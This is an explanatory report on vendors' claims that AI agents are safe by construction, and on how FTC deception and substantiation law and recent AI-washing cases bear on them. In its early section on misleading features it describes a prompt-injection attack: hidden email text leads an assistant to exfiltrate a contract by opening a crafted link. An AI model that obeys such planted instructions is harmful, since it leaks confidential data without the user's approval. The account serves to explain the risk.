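# Claims That an AI Product Is Safe Because of How It Is Built: Regulation and Verification

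## What does it mean to say that an AI product is safe because of how it is built?

A safety-by-architecture claim is a statement that a product cannot do some harmful thing because of how it is built. For example, the seller of an email assistant may write that the software cannot send a message on its own, or the seller of a chatbot may write that nobody, including the seller, can read the conversations. These claims matter because AI products now read people's mail and bank records, and some send messages without a person checking them first. Someone deciding whether to connect one to an office mailbox often has little information besides the seller's description.

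Most of these products are agents, AI systems that produce text and also take actions through software, such as sending mail or running code. An agent acts by calling tools, which are functions outside the model. For example, one mail connector in the directory of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tools such as create_draft, send_message, forward and trash_thread. The model has no direct access to the mailbox. It writes a request to use send_message with a given recipient and text, and ordinary software carries out the request or refuses it. The part of that software that allows or refuses each call is the permission layer, and many safety-by-architecture claims are claims about what this layer does.

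### The example assistant

The example assistant is an invented office product that reads an employee's mail and files. It can also open web links and draft and send mail. The employee must click a button before a message is sent, but no other action needs a click. Another company hosts the language model it uses, so the text it works on has to go to that company's computers. The seller advertises the product with the sentences "It cannot act without your approval" and "Your data cannot leave your company".

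### Behaviour, policy and construction

If buyers worry that the assistant will send messages nobody asked for, the seller could answer with a claim about behaviour ("it rarely does this"), policy ("we will not do this") or construction ("it cannot do this"). A behaviour claim gives a rate, which the seller measures by running the product many times and counting the unrequested messages, so one more such message does not make it false. A policy claim is a commitment by people, who may forget it or change it. A construction claim is that the software and hardware lack some ability, or that something other than the model's own judgement blocks it. This is the strongest of the three claims and the easiest to refute, because a single unrequested message disproves it.

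Only construction claims are safety-by-architecture claims, but sellers can switch from one kind of claim to another without any sign that the product has changed. Fyxer, whose assistant sorts mail and drafts replies, writes that the product "cannot send emails without users pressing the send button". On another page, *Enterprise-grade security for your inbox*, the company writes that the assistant "will never send an email on your behalf", which reads as a policy. Both sentences may describe the same software. An engineer with access to the code could test the word "cannot", whereas "will never" also depends on what the company decides later. Even a true "cannot" depends partly on policy, because the seller can usually remove the barrier in the next update.

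### Claims about acting alone and claims about leaking

Construction claims fall into two families according to the harm they rule out: the product acts alone, or the product leaks data.

A seller can keep a product from acting alone by leaving out the tools, so that the model can only produce text. Read-only access is a milder restriction, under which the product can look at a mailbox or a bank account but cannot change it. With human approval, the product keeps its tools, but a permission layer holds each call until a person approves it. Finally, a sandbox is a closed computing environment where an agent can run code or edit files freely, because nothing it does there should affect anything outside.

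A seller who wants to rule out leaks can run the model on the buyer's own phone or laptop, so the text never leaves the device. If the model is too large for that, the seller can isolate it in the buyer's own network or in a sealed region of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot look into. Sealed regions can be checked through remote attestation, in which the hardware issues a signed proof of which software it is running. The user's device can refuse to send anything to a machine whose proof does not match the expected software.

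Other claims of this kind concern data retention, meaning which of a customer's inputs and outputs a provider stores and for how long. A later break-in cannot expose text the provider never stored, but the provider still handles the text while the model processes it. Encryption makes text unreadable to anyone without the key. A language model ordinarily needs readable text, so the strength of an encryption claim depends on who holds the key during processing.

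Sellers make both kinds of claim on their own pages. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, the help page for a feature that connects bank accounts to the chatbot, says the feature "cannot take financial actions for you", including moving money, paying bills and making trades. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview*, written for firms that run Cohere's models on infrastructure they control, says "The data never leaves your environment". In May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a private mode for its AI assistant. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, "no one — not even Meta — can read your conversations". The mode runs on a sealed cloud system that Meta had described a year earlier in *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025).

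What such a claim covers depends on its threat model, the list of failures and attackers the seller means it to hold against. OpenAI gives part of one. It says the limits apply to Finances and its own account connections, and "do not describe the capabilities of a separate third-party app". The seller of the example assistant gives none, so a buyer cannot tell whether "Your data cannot leave your company" is meant to cover a nosy supplier, a thief with a stolen password or an employee who forwards a file to the wrong person.

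### AI washing and three ways to mislead

AI washing is marketing that overstates what a product's AI is, does or can do. The research firm Gartner (2017) was using the phrase by July 2017, though some accounts date it to 2019. Gartner complained that more than 1,000 vendors described themselves as AI vendors or claimed to use AI in their products, and it compared this to greenwashing, the practice of exaggerating a product's environmental merits.

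*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) continues the comparison by pairing each type of AI washing with a type of greenwashing. The types include claiming AI where there is none, exaggerating a system's autonomy, concealing known limitations, and publishing ethics pledges with no controls behind them. Most of these exaggerate what a product can do, whereas a false claim that a product is safe because of its architecture understates the harm it can do. The types closest to such a claim are concealed limitations and empty pledges.

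Older evidence of the gap between AI products and their descriptions comes from *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with a public database of more than 800 incidents and controversies and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a technology sold as AI or data-driven had caused harm by failing. They sorted the failures into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and communication failures, in which sellers falsified or misrepresented what a product could do. They complained that people debating AI policy assumed the products worked. A collection of reported failures cannot show how common failure is, and AI systems have improved enormously since then. The evidence on communication failures is less dated, because these failures depend on what sellers say and not on how good the models are.

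A construction claim is most plainly misleading when the feature does not exist. Raji and colleagues cite ScaleFactor, a start-up that claimed its AI could replace small firms' accountants. According to former employees, dozens of human accountants did most of the work by hand. A safety claim would mislead in the same way if it described an approval step that nobody had programmed. If the example assistant merely had an instruction to check with the employee before sending, its seller could make a behaviour claim at best, because the model could ignore the instruction.

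A feature can also exist without having the effect the seller claims. The example assistant has an approval button for sending mail, but it opens web links without approval. That leaves room for prompt injection, in which someone places text in a mail, file or web page and an AI system wrongly obeys it as an instruction. For example, an attacker sends the employee a mail with hidden text that tells the assistant to find a certain contract and then open a web address containing the contract's wording. Opening the address delivers the wording to the attacker's server, even though the assistant has sent no mail and nobody has clicked anything.

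The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* describes how hidden instructions can trick a model into sending sensitive data to an attacker's server. Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that blocks some of the ways data could get out. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, it "deterministically disables" certain tools and limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that no live request leaves the company's network. But OpenAI writes in its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, that the setting "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen" (exfiltration is the unauthorized transfer of data out of a system). Connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques all leave some risk. OpenAI therefore makes a construction claim about particular tools, but does not claim that the setting's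 construction rules out data theft.

Finally, a claim may hold for only one configuration or version of a product. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, on photos of members of the US Congress at its default setting, and the service wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95 or 99 per cent. Raji and colleagues point out that Amazon had promoted the service with thresholds of 80 or 85 per cent, and that the advice to raise them was in manuals that users did not read.

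Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*, an older help page, states that Claude's integrations do not support creating or modifying emails. Claude later became able to draft emails but still could not send them, which 9to5Google called "a notable omission". Anthropic added sending in August 2026. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, records the change and mentions no actual harm.

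Whether Claude can now send email without approval depends on the settings. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks for approval before sending each message by default. In Auto mode it can send without asking unless an automated check flags the action or the customer's organisation requires approval, and Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions". On business plans, account owners decide whether members can let Claude send messages without a prompt each time. Another Anthropic documentation page still describes the Gmail connector as read-only and unable to create, send or modify mail. That page is probably outdated rather than deceptive, but a buyer who reads only that page will believe a claim about how the product is built that is no longer true.

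### Why buyers cannot check for themselves

Elsayed argues that AI washing and greenwashing both work because outsiders find technical claims hard to verify. The example assistant's permission layer and model run on computers that belong to the seller or its suppliers, and the buyer sees only a screen. The consent form for connecting a mailbox is too coarse to help. Google's developer documentation describes the Gmail permission for writing drafts as "Manage drafts and send emails" and lists no permission that covers drafts alone. A buyer who connects the assistant to Gmail therefore gives it the power to send, and only the seller's software requires a click before it does. Companies that distribute other firms' tools are not much better able to check them. Anthropic warns customers that it "cannot verify" that such tools "will work as intended or that they won't change".

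Using the product does not show whether the claim is true either. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse under three descriptions, in varying order. In one round, the mouse was presented as an ordinary mouse. In another, the researchers said that a machine-learning model was correcting jerky movements and speeding up long ones. In the remaining round, each student rested a hand on a sensor that supposedly steered the cursor by heart rate, blood oxygen and sweat. Neither kind of assistance was real, and the mouse and its settings never changed.

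Before each round, the students rated how well they expected to do compared with the other set-ups, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). The plain mouse averaged 3.61, the "predictive" mouse 5.57 and the "biosensor" mouse 5.64. The researchers then measured throughput, which is the difficulty of a movement divided by the time it takes, with smaller and more distant targets counted as more difficult. Throughput was 5.54, 5.57 and 5.60 bits per second respectively, and error rates were 9.0, 8.2 and 9.0 per cent. None of these differences in performance was statistically significant, and ratings of workload and usability did not differ reliably either. But most students reported noticing some AI support, and when the interviewers asked directly about deception, nobody had suspected any.

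The sample was small and mostly technical students, and the researchers sized it to detect a medium effect, so they could have missed a slight benefit or harm from the label. They also studied a performance feature in a harmless task, which bears on safety claims only by analogy, though the analogy is a good one. Each student made 675 clicks without realising that the advertised feature was missing, and a missing safety feature would be harder to notice because it is rarely needed. An employee could use the example assistant for a year without encountering a prompt injection, and if a contract did leak through a web link, the screen might not show it.

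Buyers therefore rely on other people's knowledge. Some rely on certification, a third party's written statement that a product or company meets a named standard. Fyxer, for instance, shows security certifications on the same page as its "cannot" claim. Consumer law instead places duties on the seller, who is in a position to know. In the United States, a deceptive practice is a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable buyers about something that matters to their choice. A seller that makes a factual claim must already have evidence for it, called substantiation. The standard in US orders is competent and reliable evidence, which means tests or other proof that experts in the field accept as sound and that qualified people have produced objectively. These orders are often consent orders, which are binding settlements with an agency. The company usually makes no admission, but it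 can face penalties if it breaches the order.

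## What must a seller be able to prove under US law?

The main US rule for such claims is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which outlaws unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. The Act does not define "deceptive", so the agency explained its approach in an October 1983 letter to the chairman of a House committee, known as the Policy Statement on Deception. Under that statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does (FTC, 1983). Courts have approved this test, and according to a legal outline from the advertisers' association ANA (2025), the agency does not have to prove actual injury.

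A seller can break Section 5 by making a false or misleading claim, or by making a claim without adequate evidence at the time. The seller of the example assistant could face either charge over "It cannot act without your approval".

### What buyers take the claim to mean

An express claim is stated outright, so its meaning is clear from the words themselves. An implied claim is one that buyers infer from an advertisement that doesn't state it directly. To find implied claims, the FTC looks at the whole document, the nature of the claim and how phrases are placed next to each other. It sometimes also uses surveys or expert testimony. In a case about the mouthwash Listerine, the label had "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line that mentioned colds and sore throats. The FTC concluded that the label implied Listerine could prevent or cure colds, although the label never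 stated this directly.

The seller of the example assistant expressly claims that it takes no action without the employee's approval. Next to "Your data cannot leave your company", that claim may also imply that an outsider cannot use the assistant to steal documents, though neither claim mentions outsiders.

A seller can also mislead by omission, even when every sentence is literally true. Suppose the seller changed the advertisement to the accurate claim "It cannot send mail without your approval" but did not mention that the assistant opens web links by itself. An office that chose the product to keep its contracts private could still be misled. Omissions do not always break the law, because the FTC considers what belief the advertisement as a whole creates.

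Under the reasonable-consumer element, sellers are not liable for unreasonable readings of their claims. The FTC's example is a buyer who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable even if most buyers do not share it, and misleading a "significant minority" of reasonable buyers is enough for liability. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The assistant's seller could not defend itself by explaining that "act" meant "send mail" if a significant minority of reasonable buyers took it to include opening links.

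Materiality is the easiest element to show here. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because a business is unlikely to pay to advertise something its customers do not care about. It also treats claims that significantly involve safety as material. The seller may try to rebut this presumption with evidence, but would have to argue that buyers did not care whether the assistant acts on its own.

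### Fine print and puffery

The FTC judges the overall impression, and many people read only the headline, so accurate text further down the page may not make up for a false headline. In a 1962 case against the grocery chain Giant Food, the agency agreed that very few readers would read the fine print. It also rejected a formal disclaimer from Listerine's maker that conceded the product did not prevent colds absolutely but then promised fewer of them.

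Qualifications can work if readers are bound to see them. In a contest case, the FTC accepted that the body of an advertisement corrected its headline, because people had to read the body to enter. In 1976 an appeals court rejected the FTC's view that no added wording could fix the slogan "Instant Tax Refund". A help page listing the actions that need no click would therefore do little to help the assistant's seller. The seller would be much safer with a headline such as "It asks before it sends mail, but it opens links on its own".

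The FTC (2026) took the same approach in a policy statement on AI that it proposed in July and opened to comment until the end of that month. The statement concerns companies that secretly steer their systems' answers towards ideological aims, so it does not cover what agents can do. *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, reports that the proposal relies on the standard deception test. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that a disclosure would have to be clear, conspicuous and sufficient to change what consumers expect, and that companies could not bury it in their terms of service.

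Puffery is exaggeration that ordinary buyers do not take seriously, and the FTC generally does not challenge it. "The assistant you have always dreamed of" would be puffery. But the category has limits. When a company argued that calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery, the agency replied that the phrase, in the midst of other gross exaggerations, would lead buyers to believe the antenna was better than others. "It cannot act without your approval" is even further from puffery, because an engineer can check whether it is true.

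The FTC is also slower to bring a case when a product is cheap, often bought and easy for buyers to judge, because a seller who lies about it loses repeat customers. An AI office assistant is much harder to judge, because an approval step that fails only under attack can seem to work for years.

### Evidence before the claim

The duty to hold evidence in advance goes back to a 1972 decision about advertising by the drug company Pfizer, in which the FTC held that an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a product claim before making it. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* (1973), a student note in the *Duke Law Journal*, emphasised that this applied "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true". The reasoning was that buyers should not have to take an "economic gamble" on whether a product works as described, a phrase quoted in *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021), a history from BBB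 National Programs, which runs the advertising industry's self-regulation.

The FTC based its Pfizer decision on unfairness because the company's advertisements had not misled anyone about scientific testing. It later added a deception theory, under which a seller who makes an objective claim implies having grounds for it, so a buyer who relies on a groundless claim is misled. The FTC (1984) confirmed in a policy statement on substantiation that a firm without a reasonable basis for its claims commits both an unfair and a deceptive practice. The duty to have a reasonable basis also covers implied claims, as long as the advertisement can reasonably be read that way.

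Under the 1984 statement, a seller that makes a claim without proof breaks the law even if it proves the claim later. If the assistant's seller publishes its sentence in March, first tests the product in June and finds that the claim holds, it has still broken the law. In practice the FTC may decline to sue if the claim turns out to be true, or may seek a narrower order, but it does not let a firm that had no evidence make up for that by creating it afterward. When the charge is that the claim is false, the date of the evidence does not matter. A seller that claims a particular kind of support must have that support, so "independent tests prove it cannot act without your approval" would require independent tests.

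### How much evidence

If the seller mentions no particular support for its claim, the amount of evidence it needs depends on six factors in the 1984 statement: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of developing the evidence, and the amount experts in the field consider reasonable. An attorney who helped draft the Pfizer opinion described its criteria on an FTC website as a "sliding scale". The FTC does not assign weights to the factors, so applying them to a claim such as "It cannot act without your approval" takes judgement.

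The type of claim raises the requirement, because the seller is making a specific promise about safety. For health and safety claims, the FTC has defined a reasonable basis as "competent and reliable scientific evidence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2011). The firm notes that this standard also covers many claims about how well a product works, so it could apply even if an unwanted email injures nobody. The product also raises the requirement, because the assistant has access to a whole mailbox, the buyer cannot inspect its software, and each update may change what it can do.

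If the claim is false, an employee who believed it has probably stopped watching the assistant. The employee cannot recall a contract sent to an outsider. Much weaker evidence would be enough for an assistant that only sorted mail into folders, because the employee could move a misplaced message back.

The benefits of a true claim are a reason to require less proof. An office that can trust the approval step can hand over routine work without supervising every stage. If the FTC demanded more proof than any seller could afford, buyers would lose useful information.

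The cost of evidence depends on how broad the claim is. The seller can cheaply list every tool the assistant can call and check whether the permission layer holds each call until someone clicks to approve it. That check would turn up the link-opening tool and reveal that the claim is false as written. Showing that an attacker cannot get around the layer would cost far more. A seller that skipped the cheap check would find it hard to argue that the evidence was too expensive.

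Expert opinion is the least settled of the six factors. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), wrote that the standards for evidence about AI performance "are still being developed" and will probably require information on how the seller trained and tested the model. Together, the factors call for solid evidence even for the narrow claim about sending mail, and considerably more for the claim the seller published.

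### Why "cannot" needs more than "designed to"

The closest precedent is an appeals court ruling on tyre advertising, the Sixth Circuit's *Firestone Tire & Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1973). From December 1967 to May 1968, Firestone advertised "The Safe Tire" and told readers that whatever they paid, "you get a safe tire". The company and the FTC agreed that Firestone had used the best manufacturing and inspection methods known to the industry, and that even those methods could not ensure that every tyre was free of defects.

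Firestone argued that the advertisement assured buyers only that it had done everything humanly and technically possible or, in today's terms, that it had designed the tyres to be safe. The FTC replied that the claim was absolute and unqualified, and that the agreed facts showed it was false. In Firestone's own survey, 15.3 per cent of a scientifically selected sample of tyre buyers took the advertisement to mean that every tyre was absolutely safe however people used it, or absolutely free of defects. The court found it hard to overturn a finding of deception if the advertisement had misled 15 per cent of buyers, or even 10 per cent.

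Firestone had not used the word "cannot". A seller that does use it makes the absolute claim expressly, so the FTC would not need a survey to establish what the sentence means. The FTC has also challenged other absolute claims. In a case that began in 1970, *In the Matter of Standard Oil Company of California, et al.*, it ordered the company to stop misrepresenting that a petrol additive would produce "pollution-free exhaust". It also alleged that the face-recognition company IntelliVision lacked adequate support for the claim that its software "can't be fooled" by a photo or video. The agency treated that claim, that a product cannot fail in a certain way, as a statement of fact that needed evidence.

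A seller who says a product is "designed to ask for your approval" is describing its own work, and could support the claim with specifications, code and reviews, which are roughly what Firestone had. The claim that the product "cannot act without your approval" covers every use, so the same documents support it only as far as they show that the design leaves no way for the product to act without approval. Careful wording is not a complete defence. If the seller prints "designed to" under a picture of a padlock, buyers may well conclude that the product is secure, and the FTC would judge the advertisement by that impression.

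*Firestone* does not forbid absolute claims. No factory could guarantee a perfect tyre, but ordinary software can reliably refuse a particular function call, so a claim like "cannot send mail without a click" might be completely true. The seller has a legal problem when reasonable buyers take the claim to cover more than the software blocks.

The same ruling also shows that an accurate test can be too narrow for the claim based on it. Firestone advertised that another tyre would "stop 25% quicker". In ten runs at 15 miles an hour on one wet, smooth concrete surface, the tyre stopped in 53.2 feet on average, 29.8 per cent shorter than the 75.8 feet for a tyre of standard width. Nobody challenged the accuracy of the test, but the Sixth Circuit upheld the FTC's finding that one surface was too little for a claim about roads in general. The agency's own expert had used five surfaces and about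 65 sets of tyres when trying to develop a standard for traction. The judges added that they were "by no means sure" the claim was false, but they had to decide only whether Firestone had the evidence. A seller that has tested its approval step only on a few hundred ordinary emails is in a similar position, because it has not tested emails written by an attacker.

### The standard in AI orders

Recent orders about AI products turn these principles into detailed duties. The FTC's *Decision and Order* for IntelliVision bars the company from making claims about how accurate or unbiased its face recognition is, or how well it detects spoofing, unless it has "competent and reliable testing" when it makes them. The order defines this as testing that is based on the expertise of professionals in the relevant area, conducted and evaluated objectively by qualified people, and "generally accepted by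 experts in the profession to yield accurate and reliable results".

The order also requires IntelliVision to record the dates, methods and results of all its tests. For the test images, it must record their sources, how many there were, how many different people they showed, and how it altered them to vary the angle or lighting. It must also record any information it collected on the subjects' demographics and skin tone, and keep anything that "calls into question or contradicts" the results. A company under such a duty cannot show the FTC only its best test.

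The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) for Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, uses the broader term "competent and reliable evidence", which includes "tests, analyses, research, studies, or other evidence" that meet similar conditions. As proposed in April 2025, the order also requires that the evidence be "sufficient in quality, quantity, and timeliness" by the accepted standards of the field, and that the company weigh it against all the relevant and reliable evidence. Workado must have this evidence whenever it makes or repeats a claim. It must also keep a record of why it thought the test data suited the expected use and how it kept training data out of the tests. The FTC later approved a final order that kept the core requirement of competent and reliable evidence at the time of the claim.

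A proof or code review showing that every tool call passes through the permission layer is an analysis rather than a test, so it fits more easily under Workado's definition than under IntelliVision's. The word "timeliness" in the Workado wording, together with the duty to have evidence each time the claim is repeated, suggests that tests on last year's version would not support this year's advertisement. For example, an older test showing that Claude's Gmail connector could not send mail became out of date when the connector gained that ability.

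Each order binds only the company it names and covers only one type of product. Both arose from claims about rates, such as the share of texts a detector classifies correctly, which a company can estimate from a sample. Neither order specifies how many attempts without a failure would justify "cannot", or whether skilled attackers must make the attempts. Neither sets a threat model, so it is unclear whether the claim must hold against a dishonest employee or only against a stranger's email. The orders require testers to be "qualified" but not independent. Their definitions also assume tests that experts generally accept, and no such test exists yet for agents that handle mail. The FTC could fill these gaps case by case, but until it does, a seller has to guess what would satisfy it.

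### Business customers and suppliers

The FTC applies the same rules to claims made to businesses as to claims made to consumers, so companies that buy office software are also protected, as Fleischaker (2026) explains in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, written for the law firm Holland & Knight. As of May 2026, seven of the agency's last eight AI-washing cases concerned claims made to businesses, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026).

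The audience still affects what the claim means. Under the 1983 statement, the FTC judges an advertisement for prescription drugs in light of what doctors know. It might accept that a head of IT would read "cannot act" more narrowly than an office manager would. That could help a seller that markets only to technical buyers, but the example assistant's seller advertises to offices in general.

A company that never dealt with the buyer can also be liable under the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine, which covers firms that give other firms the means to deceive. In May 2026 the FTC used it against two small marketing firms that had allegedly supplied CMG Media with misleading sales material about an advertising tool. The agency has narrowed the doctrine, and in December 2025 it withdrew an earlier order against the AI writing service Rytr, partly because that order had stretched the doctrine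 too far. But DLA Piper reports that the agency still considers it proper to use the doctrine against firms that supply sellers with deceptive marketing material. The company that hosts the example assistant's language model could therefore be liable if it gave the seller a leaflet falsely claiming that customer data never leaves the buyer's network, and the seller passed the claim on. Supplying only the model would not make it liable under this doctrine.

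### States, competitors and the industry's own body

Section 5 gives private parties no right to sue, but every state has its own statute against deceptive practices. State attorneys general enforce these statutes, and many of the statutes also let customers sue. Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, which also covers false statements of fact in advertising. A rival assistant maker that lost customers to a false claim about what a product "cannot" do would have the money and the technical staff to prove the claim false.

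Private plaintiffs usually have a harder task than the FTC because they generally have to show that the claim is false or misleading, not just that the seller had no evidence for it. A competitor would need to find the link-opening flaw in the example assistant, while the FTC could start by asking for the seller's test records.

The advertising industry also regulates itself through the National Advertising Division, a programme of BBB National Programs that reviews national advertising for accuracy. Its decisions are not legally binding, but Fleischaker notes that they create a public record which regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers use. In AI advertising, the division has objected to sellers marketing features before release, to demonstrations that imply better performance than the product can consistently deliver, and to productivity claims based only on users' perceptions. A favourable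 decision gives sellers limited protection, because the FTC still judges each claim itself.

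## What have US agencies done about false AI claims?

In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, five cases against companies it accused of using AI to deceive people or overstating what their AI could do. Lina Khan, then the FTC chair, said in the announcement that there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Three of the companies (Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine) sold online shops or training with promises that AI would bring buyers large profits. DoNotPay sold a legal chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". Rytr sold a writing assistant that, according to the FTC, could produce fake customer reviews in bulk.

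The FTC kept bringing such cases after the change of president in January 2025, but counts of them differ. DLA Piper counted thirteen AI-washing cases between 2024 and May 2026. Fleischaker writes that the agency started more than a dozen in 2025 alone, but DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) lists only three between April 2025 and February 2026. AI washing is not a legal category, so each count depends on which cases the lawyer includes.

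### The main cases

Eight of the cases show the range of claims the FTC has challenged. All the companies settled, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

| Company and product | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, legal chatbot (September 2024) | The "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | The company never tested whether the chatbot matched a human lawyer | $193,000, and a notice to customers about the service's limits |
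| Evolv, weapons scanner (November 2024) | The scanner used AI to detect weapons and ignore harmless items | It missed weapons in schools and flagged harmless belongings | Ban on unsupported claims; some schools could cancel their contracts |
| IntelliVision, face recognition (December 2024) | The software had no gender or racial bias, learned from millions of faces, and could not be fooled by a photo or video | The company lacked evidence on bias and spoofing, and had trained on images of about 100,000 people | No payment; future claims need competent and reliable testing |
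| accessiBe, website plug-in (January 2025) | The plug-in could make any website meet accessibility guidelines | It left basic parts of websites, such as menus and headings, inaccessible | $1 million, and a ban on unsupported claims of compliance |
| Workado, detector of AI-written text (April 2025) | 98 per cent accuracy | 53 per cent accuracy on general-purpose text | No payment; the company must hold evidence, notify customers and file four yearly reports |
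| Growth Cave, software for selling online courses (January 2026) | AI would automate "nearly 100%" of the process | Users had to upload advertisements, set appointments and enter messages themselves | Orders against false claims that AI will raise profits or efficiency |
| Air AI, business opportunities built on conversational AI (2026) | Buyers would earn substantial sums and could get refunds | The earnings claims were false, and the company refused refunds to customers who qualified | $18 million judgment, of which the operators pay $50,000; ban on selling business opportunities |
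| CMG Media (Cox Media Group), "Active Listening" (May 2026) | AI listened to conversations near smart devices and targeted local advertisements, with consumers' consent | The firms had no such tool, no voice data and no consent | $930,000 from three firms, and a ban on misrepresenting the service |

The earnings cases are ordinary fraud cases with AI in the sales pitch. According to the FTC, Ecommerce Empire Builders charged almost $2,000 for training and tens of thousands of dollars for a "done for you" shop. In May 2025 its owner accepted a ban on selling business opportunities and agreed to hand over assets for refunds. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that FBA Machine guaranteed income from shops run with AI software and took more than $15 million from its customers. The FTC could have brought much the same case if the sellers had promised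 profits from ordinary software, because the false claims were about income and refunds.

In the accuracy cases, the FTC had to look at how a product performed. Workado told customers it had developed its detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the company had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, and cited independent testing that put the detector's accuracy at 53 per cent. Chris Mufarrige, the agency's director of consumer protection, compared this to a coin toss. A buyer who checked a few essays might have been satisfied, since the model had been trained on that kind of text.

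The DoNotPay and IntelliVision cases were more about missing evidence. The FTC said that DoNotPay had not employed any lawyers to judge its chatbot's work. It also said that IntelliVision's training images came from about 100,000 people, and that the company had used software to create variants of the same pictures. The agency did not need to show that a photo had ever fooled IntelliVision's product to challenge the company's claim about spoofing.

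The Evolv case was the most closely related to physical safety. In its complaint, the FTC described an October 2022 incident in which someone carried a seven-inch knife into a school that used an Evolv scanner and stabbed a student. The settlement let certain schools leave contracts that usually ran for several years. Evolv had sold the scanner as protection, so a false claim about it could lead a school to relax other precautions, as an office might after a false claim about the example assistant.

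In the clearest case of an advertised feature that did not exist, CMG Media and two smaller marketing firms told small businesses that their "Active Listening" tool picked up relevant conversations. The FTC alleged that the firms were not listening to anyone and were instead buying email lists from data brokers and reselling them at a large markup. The FTC (2026) made the orders final on 27 August, requiring CMG to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each. The case is a useful guide to claims about how a product is built because the agency could refute this one by establishing that the software was missing.

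### One case about what a product cannot do

Twelve cases are easy to classify: the eight in the table, the three earnings cases from Operation AI Comply, and Rytr. Five concern earnings (Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, FBA Machine, Growth Cave and Air AI), and five concern how well a product works (DoNotPay, Evolv, IntelliVision, accessiBe and Workado). CMG sold a feature it allegedly did not have, and the Rytr case concerned what customers might do with its tool.

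Only Evolv and IntelliVision made claims that bore directly on safety or security. Only IntelliVision claimed that something could not happen, and the FTC's challenge to that claim was one allegation among several in a case mainly about bias and accuracy. None of the twelve cases concerned an AI product that acted without permission or leaked its customers' data. The FTC has challenged claims about encryption and data handling in other cases, such as the one against the video-call company Zoom, but those are privacy and security cases.

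One explanation is that agents with access to people's mailboxes are new. A more lasting one is that victims of false earnings claims know what they have lost. Someone who spent $20,000 on an online shop that made no sales has a reason to complain and a receipt as evidence. If the example assistant's approval step has a gap that nobody has exploited, customers have nothing to report, and the FTC may never learn of the gap.

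Like a "cannot" claim, accessiBe's accessibility claim allowed no exceptions. It covered "any" website, so one inaccessible site was enough to refute it. But blind users run into inaccessible menus every day and can describe the problem, whereas the victim of a prompt injection may not notice it.

### The AI Action Plan and the Rytr reversal

The Trump administration has narrowed what the FTC may object to in AI products. In July 2025 it published America's AI Action Plan, which directed the agency to review all investigations begun under the previous administration for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The plan also called for the FTC to review its existing orders and, where appropriate, seek to modify or set aside any that did so.

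The agency applied this instruction to the Rytr order. Rytr's software had more than 40 uses, including a feature for writing testimonials and reviews. A customer could type very little and get a detailed, genuine-sounding review, and some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. In 2024 the FTC concluded that faking reviews was the feature's "likely only use". It charged Rytr with an unfair practice and with giving users the means to deceive others. Rytr then accepted a consent order that barred it from offering any service for generating reviews.

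In December 2025 the FTC reopened the case and set the order aside, with Rytr's consent. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* explains that the agency now found that its own complaint showed no violation. The charge of supplying the means to deceive failed because the FTC had not alleged that Rytr made a deceptive statement, that the tool was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or should have known what customers were doing with it. The agency rejected the unfairness charge because it found no evidence that the reviews had caused consumers substantial injury or were likely to. It reasoned that almost all tools have lawful and unlawful uses, and that a broad theory of liability would also condemn the makers of pencils and printers.

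The decision repeated objections that two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, had made when they voted against the original order. By December 2025 Ferguson was the chairman, and two of the FTC's five seats were filled, both by Republicans. Hogan Lovells notes that in 25 years the agency had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a few times, nearly always to modify an order rather than cancel it.

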